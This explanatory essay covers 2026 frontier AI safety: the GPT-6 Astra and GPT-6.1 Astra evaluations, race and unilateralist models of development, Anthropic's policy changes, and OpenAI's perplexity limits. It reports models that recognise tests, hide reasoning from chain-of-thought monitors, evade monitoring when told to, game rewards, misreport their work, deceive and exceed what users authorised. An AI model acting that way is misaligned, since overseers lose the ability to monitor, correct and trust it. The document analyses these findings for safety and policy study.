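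Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence that awareness does not explain the whole improvement, but it doesn't rule out awareness that a model does not write down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

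### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning, or chain of thought, had become a less reliable guide to what the model intends. The model reasons more briefly, omits more of the evidence that would reveal misbehaviour, and can do more without written reasoning. It is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. When users gave instructions about the form or content of medium-length reasoning, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

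When told in tests to hide what it was doing, Astra sometimes succeeded, even against parts of the monitoring system OpenAI uses internally. Monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, which should limit what it can hide. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, argues that OpenAI's confidence on this point is unjustified and that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign. METR had similarly said it might worry more about a model that misbehaved much less than Sol.

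OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed better alignment, which it regards as the main protection, with monitoring as a second layer. But the two layers are not separate, because in the simulation of coding tasks OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning. A model that reveals less in its reasoning will therefore seem better aligned even if it behaves no better.

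Astra had 47% as many serious flags as Sol. Worse monitoring could explain the whole difference if the monitor caught, for example, 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's. That would be a large drop, and in other tests a monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Astra probably did improve, but the flags alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

OpenAI said it would not let monitoring decline further beyond some limit unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It promised to explain its approach later.

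### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it had cancelled the launch because the model had not met the company's standards in internal tests. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

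Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and obeying rules. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, but one that always finds a way round will eventually bypass a rule that someone set on purpose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been very persistent.

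The cancellation shows that OpenAI will drop a planned product because of a model's behavior, even without proof that the model would cause serious harm. It also shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. Less than four weeks after OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, it announced that a more capable version had regressed. Good results for one model are therefore weak evidence about its successor, even within the same family.

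Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to train the model further for later versions of GPT-6. If OpenAI trains it against the tests it failed, the model may learn to pass them without losing the underlying tendency. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford raised this problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* and called for evidence that any improvement extends beyond those tests.

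The experts quoted there welcomed the decision, but Barez thought such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process and wanted independent oversight. He saw real momentum for a slowdown, but asked how developers would use a pause and how to keep outside evaluation from serving the companies' interests. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing down "isn't the point", and wanted governments to set enforceable limits instead.

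Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He wanted companies to slow deployment while they continued research. His comparison is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but it makes the proof seem too easy. A brake works the same way on a test track as on the road, but a model may behave differently in use than it did in testing. Baronchelli added that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict, and that the published information did not show how likely this model was to do harm.

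In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary court order to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. The order would place the burden of proof on OpenAI and prevent it from being the only judge of its own evidence. But outside testers would face the same difficulty with models that recognise when they are being tested.

### Staff who doubt that unreleased models can be released

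*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

The sources gave technical reasons that resemble the published findings on Astra. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at gaming their rewards, and the most advanced models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. One researcher said that if developers make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

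An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and might slow down or hold back models even at a cost. The spokesperson also rejected the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company.

Mills's report is good evidence that a serious dispute exists, but much weaker evidence about the models. Her sources are unnamed, and the report contains no test data that an outsider could check. It also doesn't include the number of employees who hold each view, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones. Business Today's *Stop training new models* and an article in Daily Sabah repeat the claims, but both rely on Axios, so neither independently confirms them.

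Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such fears as a distraction but said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He treats the models as safe until someone shows otherwise. The employees who want to stop training would reply that if a model can deceive its testers, the proof may come too late. Huang sells the chips that developers use for training, but neither his financial interest nor the employees' anxiety settles whether the models are dangerous.

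### Why people with the same evidence still disagree

People inside a company may share less evidence than outsiders assume. Someone who reads monitoring alerts all day sees a model at its worst, while someone who builds products with it mostly sees it succeed. They might still disagree after sharing all their information, because they may also disagree about what they are deciding. The researcher who told Axios that models would be able to trick people was talking about systems smarter than humans. A colleague could accept that forecast and still want to release a current model, because the release decision is a judgement about a particular product.

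They may also compare release with different alternatives. If the company will keep using the model internally either way, releasing it adds the risk from outside customers but also brings revenue, outside scrutiny and help for defenders. If the alternative is not to train the model, the risk of internal use also counts against release. An employee who prefers release to internal use alone might therefore still wish the company had never built the model.

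People can disagree about whether to release a model solely because they disagree about how reliable the tests are. Suppose Ruth and Omar both begin with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and agree that safe models pass 90% of the time. Ruth thinks dangerous models pass 20% of the time, while Omar thinks 80% pass because most of them recognise the test. If the model passes, Ruth's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous falls to 2.4% and Omar's falls to 9%. If both accept a risk of up to 5%, Ruth would vote to release the model and Omar would vote to hold it.

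Ruth and Omar need to know whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, and more passes on similar tests would not show them that. The UK AI Security Institute is running further experiments on this with Astra, which often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, its 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

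## How the developer with the lowest risk estimate can decide what gets built

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision bound only OpenAI. Another developer with a similar model could have judged its own model safe enough and released it. When companies decide independently, the public gets such a model as soon as one of them finds the risk acceptable, even if all the others disagree.

### The unilateralist's curse

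In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the case to illustrate how an action happens too often when many actors can each take it alone, because the actor who most overestimates its value decides. This is true even if all of them want only what is best for everyone.

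In their model, each of *N* developers wants to release a system only if its true value to the world is positive. Nobody knows the true value, so each developer estimates it with a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so releasing the system would do harm, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer releases the system if its estimate is above 0, which requires an error greater than 1. A single developer makes such an error 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is 1 − 0.841^*N*, which is 58% for five developers and 82% for ten.

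None of these developers is reckless or biased, and the average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth. But the developer with the most optimistic estimate decides what gets built, and that estimate tends to be more optimistic when there are more developers. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the object was worth.

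The figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all of them rely on the same flawed test and make exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release stays at 16% however many developers there are. If the errors of five developers have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 41%. Real developers' errors are probably partly correlated, since they read one another's research and use similar tests. Shared errors make it less likely that a single developer is wrong alone, but more likely that all of them are wrong at once, in which case asking another developer would not reveal the mistake.

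The model also assumes that developers care only about the common good. If each one also expects a private gain worth 0.5, it will release whenever its estimate is above −0.5. The chance of a harmful release then rises to 31% for one developer and 84% for five.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position become less willing to act alone. One way to do this is to share data and reasoning. If the five developers with independent errors acted on the average of their estimates, they would release the harmful system about 1% of the time instead of 58%. But companies guard their results for commercial reasons, and some findings are dangerous to spread. People may also still disagree after sharing everything, as the forecasters did in 2023.

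A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It should ask what it would believe if it learned that every other developer had decided against release, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a developer's estimate of a project's value should be before it acts, assuming that the true values of projects are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate should be above 0.54 if there are two developers and above 1 if there are four.

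With four developers, raising everyone's bar from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone releases the harmful system from about 50% to 9%. The higher bar does little to block beneficial systems, since one with a true value of +1 would still reach the public 94% of the time. But if one of the four keeps its bar at 0, the chance of a harmful release is 21%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the least cautious developer.

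The remaining remedy is for developers to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. If five developers took a majority vote on the harmful system, they would release it only 3% of the time. In 1974 American microbiologists made a collective decision of this kind when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers together. Their moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

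Deciding who gets a vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who thought the project too dangerous and therefore never acquired the ability. In AI, it would leave out everyone who declined to start or join a company because of the risk, and the billions of people who would live with the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether a group should give a vote to a member who intends to go ahead however the vote turns out.

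### A race in which everyone understands the risk

Mistakes in judging risk are enough to produce the unilateralist's curse, even if developers aren't competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies the reverse situation, in which every team judges the risk correctly and takes it anyway because it wants to be first.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers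 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* if the team wins. Since the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or stay completely safe if that value is at least 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the danger of its own system affects its decision less.

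The table gives the probability of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Here, as in most versions of the model, more teams mean more danger. Knowledge also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a small lead means little safety. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the first row, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores with each new model, which brings them closer to the last row, though they know less about one another's unreleased models.

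Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Adding teams can also lower the risk in one situation, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high *μ*). Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

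The model assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner's system can do harm, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. It also covers only what teams know about capability. Proof that rivals are taking precautions could have the opposite effect, because it could make an agreement to go slowly easier to keep.

### Why more competitors may favour the less cautious

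Carlsmith expects both mistakes and rivalry to matter more as the number of developers grows. Some will be overconfident, some will care less about harm to others, and some will operate where regulators and lawsuits can't reach them. Developers who spend less on alignment can spend more on capabilities, so the least cautious may pull ahead. The others would then have to either cut their own precautions or let the least cautious have the most powerful systems. A careful company might release a system that fails its own standards because it expects a competitor's to be worse.

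He compares this to climate change, in which each emitter adds little to a harm that falls mostly on others. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem has continued to grow. A clear warning is not enough to stop a harm if many actors profit from ignoring it.

Carlsmith has serious reservations about this argument. Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they do not sell increasingly dangerous drugs, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and the market keep standards up. Some failures would ruin the product, just as a plane that can't stay in the air is useless. More cautious developers may have better access to money and talented staff. He warns that abstract models of competition are very different from real politics.

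These reservations are most convincing for faults that customers can see. If a model behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to misbehave, customers see no fault to punish beforehand. The comparison with drugs also depends on regulators who can refuse to approve a product, and in November 2026 Amodei was still proposing an outline of US legislation on advanced AI.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also reward caution. When people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the race model, safety would then add to a team's score as well as subtract from it. His claim is plausible, but he gives no figures and heads a company that benefits from it. He also concedes that the strategy works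 best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field.

### Underestimating a risk and accepting it

A developer that releases a dangerous model may have underestimated the danger, or may have recognized it and released the model anyway. Suppose one company puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and accepts anything below 1%, while another puts it at 3% and accepts anything below 5%. Both release the model. If the true figure is 3%, the first company needs better evidence. The second already has the right estimate, so more tests would not stop the release, but making the company liable for any harm could.

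The two companies would act differently only if circumstances changed. A convincing test that put the risk at 3% would stop the first company but not the second. If every rival agreed to wait, the second company might wait too, because it would no longer lose ground. The first would see little need to, since it thinks the model is safe. Outsiders rarely see one of these changes happen alone. After an accident, for example, evidence about the danger comes with bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits, any of which could explain why a company stops.

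The two causes can also combine. A company that would lose billions of dollars by waiting has a reason to find its own tests convincing, and its leaders may come to believe sincerely that the risk is low. In that case, asking whether the leaders are honest won't reveal that competition produced their low estimate.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

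Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a published plan for reducing risks and subjects the company's risk reports to outside review.

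This was unusually clear evidence about the company's acceptance of risk, because it came from the company's stated rule rather than its conduct. The rule allows a company to believe a model is dangerous and continue anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his follow-up post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, that the risk reports are meant to be candid about models that pose a risk in absolute terms but add little to the existing risk.

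Suppose a competitor's model creates a 2% chance of disaster, and a similar model from Anthropic would raise it to 2.2%. If Anthropic holds back, the world still faces a 2% risk, and Anthropic loses money and influence that it might have used to make AI safer. This argument is reasonable for one company but has worse effects if every company adopts it. In the example with five developers and a harmful system, an average of 0.8 developers release it when each follows only its own estimate. If all of them also match any rival that goes first, one release leads to five, and the average rises to 2.9. The most optimistic developer then decides for all five. Anthropic's rule permits but does not require it to follow a rival, so the real effect would be smaller.

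Defenders and critics disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic broke. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, replies that people relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another in future. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly and in advance.

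A pledge that lapses when competitors refuse to join gives them a reason to join only if they want it to survive. But a company that pauses alone may lose its place in the race to a less careful one. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had issued four more versions by July. Rivals would find it hard to rely on a policy that changes so often.

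It is less clear whether Anthropic has needed the new rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. If Anthropic believes this, it kept developing its models because it thought they were safe enough, and would have done so under the old policy too.

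On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company voluntarily did part of what it had stopped promising to do, which is evidence against the view that the February change showed indifference to risk. But pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training new models or using them internally.

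### The call to slow down in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He considered the pause proposed in 2023 pointless because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

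His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments, much as banks sometimes have supervisors on their premises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

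That step addresses the race more directly than it addresses the unilateralist's curse. Evaluators could show each company that its rivals are not secretly cutting corners, but evaluators can't stop a company from acting on an honest but mistaken estimate unless they have the power to delay a release.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed about the pace and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the July attack, which came from models in testing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full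 plan.

OpenAI's response could come from a company that sees a serious risk but continues because its competitors do, or from one that considers the risk manageable and evaluators a minor concession. Its pauses after the July and September incidents don't show which is true, since OpenAI was under public scrutiny when it made them. OpenAI later proposed shared limits based on how well models predict text. That proposal is better evidence, because a company that continues mainly due to competition should want its rivals to accept the same limits.

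In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This remark shows how much he wants the United States to win, but not how dangerous he thinks AI is. He may consider the risk small, or he may think that losing to China would be worse. If China offered limits that both sides could verify, his response would show which. Amodei writes that the later White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, called for steps similar to embedded evaluators, so Trump's government did not reject the whole plan.

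Amodei's own reason for not stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. In the race model, a longer lead allows the leader to be safer, but only if enmity does not also rise. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's call as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, which is some sign of rising enmity.

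Leaders can also misjudge their rivals. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and his disclosure set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Someone who greatly fears AI may likewise speed it up by overestimating how close a rival is.

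### When the most fearful decide

If people overestimate the danger, useful systems arrive late or never, including tools for defenders such as Mythos Preview. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Exaggerated fear can also leave AI under the control of a few developers. In both models, fewer developers usually mean less danger, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. But a developer that controlled the only powerful system would have great power and no rival to point out its mistakes. In the earlier example, a single developer releases the harmful system 16% of the time, compared with 3% for a majority vote of five. Having several developers decide together is therefore safer than having only one, provided that their errors are independent.

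*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, defends people who act alone. It quotes their admission that history does not clearly support a rule of conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. The employees who told Axios their fears about unreleased models also acted without their companies' consent, and a strict norm of deferring to the group might have silenced them.

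Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons, in which case the curse would have offset some of the excess caution. The historical record is also a poor guide to disempowerment, because people survived the mavericks' mistakes and could usually correct them.

Giving every party a veto creates the opposite problem from letting anyone act alone, because one party that underestimates a beneficial system can block it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions. The table compares four decision rules for five developers whose errors are independent. The harmful system has a true value of −1 and the beneficial one +1.

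| Who decides | Harmful system released | Beneficial system blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| One chosen developer | 16% | 16% |
| A majority | 3% | 3% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote makes the fewest mistakes overall, but the mistakes may not be equally bad. Suppose that harmful and beneficial systems are equally common, and that developers misjudge them at these rates however great the harm would be. Requiring unanimity then beats a majority vote only if releasing a harmful system is more than about 18 times as bad as blocking a beneficial one. Ruth's limit on acceptable risk implied that a disaster was 19 times as bad as a success was good, and Omar's implied that it was 999 times as bad. Omar would clearly want every developer to have a veto, while Ruth would see little difference between a veto and a majority vote.

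## OpenAI's proposal to limit models by how well they predict text

Developers who want to decide together when to stop need a stopping point they can all measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits based partly on log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. He also published OpenAI's own figures for the first time. He thinks the measure tracks progress well, but concedes that nobody knew in advance which abilities a model would have at a given value.

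### From probabilities to log-perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values over the whole text is the log-perplexity. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would score 0.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 90% to the three tokens in a passage. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the errors are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and their average is 0.73. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.1. The model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

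If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, its scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for a recent model correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. If it used base 2, the perplexities are about 2.0 and 1.7.

The difference between 0.99 and 0.76 compounds with each token. Over ten tokens of typical text, the better model gives the right sequence about ten times the probability that the weaker one does. Over a hundred tokens, the ratio is about ten billion.

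Pachocki also calls a language model a compressor. A computer can store a text in less space by using short codes for the tokens the model rates as likely and longer codes for the rest. At a log-perplexity of 0.99, a token takes about 1.4 bits on average, and at 0.76 it takes about 1.1. Working out what a program is for can save bits by making its next line easier to predict, so better prediction might bring more general skills.

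### The figures OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki chose these figures because the company relies on them most. He concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and his figures start with GPT-3.5. The table assumes natural logarithms.

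| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below about 2.2 | Strong hacking and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

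OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. After it switched to the model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar run of results, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. He warns that AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pre-training "as soon as 2027", and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep up.

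The score fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, although AI helped design its latest models.

### What a few points can predict

Pachocki claims that developers can extend the curve of log-perplexity to predict roughly when a model will reach 0.70, but can't tell from the curve what that model will be able to do. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

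This is a weak forecast, because he matched the abilities to the values after seeing both. If striking new abilities appeared at random, on average once for every fall of 0.05, there would still be an 80% chance of seeing at least one between 0.76 and 0.68. The forecast would probably come true even if that range had no special significance. OpenAI could run a much better test by naming an ability and a value beforehand, and also listing the abilities it did not expect.

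The record also mixes the effects of pre-training with those of what OpenAI did to its models afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason at length. The score began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Models with similar scores have therefore differed greatly in ability, and the newest models' skill at mathematics may come in large part from methods that GPT-4 never had. OpenAI could check this by giving GPT-4's base model the later training it uses now. If that model still failed at the open problems, the case for using the score would be stronger.

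The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. He also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the models after GPT-4 would then have improved more than the flat part of the curve suggests.

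People argued about the same problem online after GPT-3. One commenter wrote that nothing about a score for predicting a standard set of newspaper text showed why a model should be useful at that score and a toy at a slightly worse one. The commenter imagined a forecaster who could extend the line on the chart but had no idea at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet. An opponent replied that researchers do study how perplexity, the measure behind such scores, relates to particular tasks, and cited a Google chatbot whose answers had become more sensible almost in step with improvements in its perplexity.

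The opponent was right about some tasks. OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a set of programming problems by extrapolating from much smaller models, but someone first had to write those problems and test the smaller models on them. The 2024 experiments that tied exam results to a level of loss support Pachocki's view that loss matters, but the researchers found that level by testing models above and below it. Pachocki and the commenter agree about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

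Developers therefore have reason to expect surprises as the score falls, even if the earlier jumps came partly from how people scored the tests. But the record gives no particular reason to expect danger at 0.69 rather than at 0.74 or 0.60.

### What developers would promise

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Meeting a concrete milestone would lift the first limit, and further limits would follow. His only example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI had already found those monitors less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, and he expects current methods of checking alignment to get even worse as models become more aware of being tested. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models,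 and how to look for flaws in the argument that a model is safe, before anyone first uses one.

A limit on log-perplexity has a practical advantage over a limit on hacking or deception. Log-perplexity falls gradually during training, so a developer can tell when a model is approaching the limit and stop before it gains the unknown ability, whereas a test for hacking can only find an ability the model already has.

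A limit on the score also doesn't loosen when training methods become more efficient, which is an advantage over a limit on computing power. If a new method reaches the same score with half the computation, a developer under a fixed computing limit can build a model that would previously have needed twice as much computation. One METR employee, whose personal view Mowshowitz quotes, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than computation for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

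Most of the proposal's terms are still undefined. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), it is unclear how the milestone would be measured or who would verify it. The proposal does not yet name the "other measurements". Three OpenAI employees told critics that the company was not making a specific proposal.

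The value chosen would determine which companies the limit affects. A limit of 0.80 would rule out models that OpenAI already has, while a limit of 0.70 would let it improve its models somewhat further. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that comparable figures from other laboratories are not available. Outsiders therefore can't tell which company either limit would stop first.

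### Comparing one laboratory with another

Pachocki concedes that training data and test data both differ between developers. Davidmanheim (2026) raises a simpler difficulty in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writing that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token.

Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, and so each has a total error of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other divides it into 130, its log-perplexity is 0.62. The second model would seem to be well past the 0.68 to 0.70 window, although the two predict the passage equally well. Developers could remove the difference by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead, and the OpenAI employees said that this adjustment was not hard. Davidmanheim complains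 that a company acting in good faith should not leave it to others to explain why its rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Problems with the test data are harder to fix. A rival's model might do badly on OpenAI's code only because it wasn't trained on code written in the company's style. A public test text would be fairer, but it could leak into training data, and a model that had memorised it would score too well. An independent body could keep a secret text and test every model on it, if the companies gave it access to their models. Pachocki replies that developers will find ways to compare their models once they make transparency a goal.

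Microsoft's AI chief also objected that the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reports. Mowshowitz thinks that comparison can wait, and that the first step is to track how the score changes across each company's own models. These changes would show who is speeding up, but they would not be enough to set a common limit, because a company could meet its own target and still be far ahead of everyone else.

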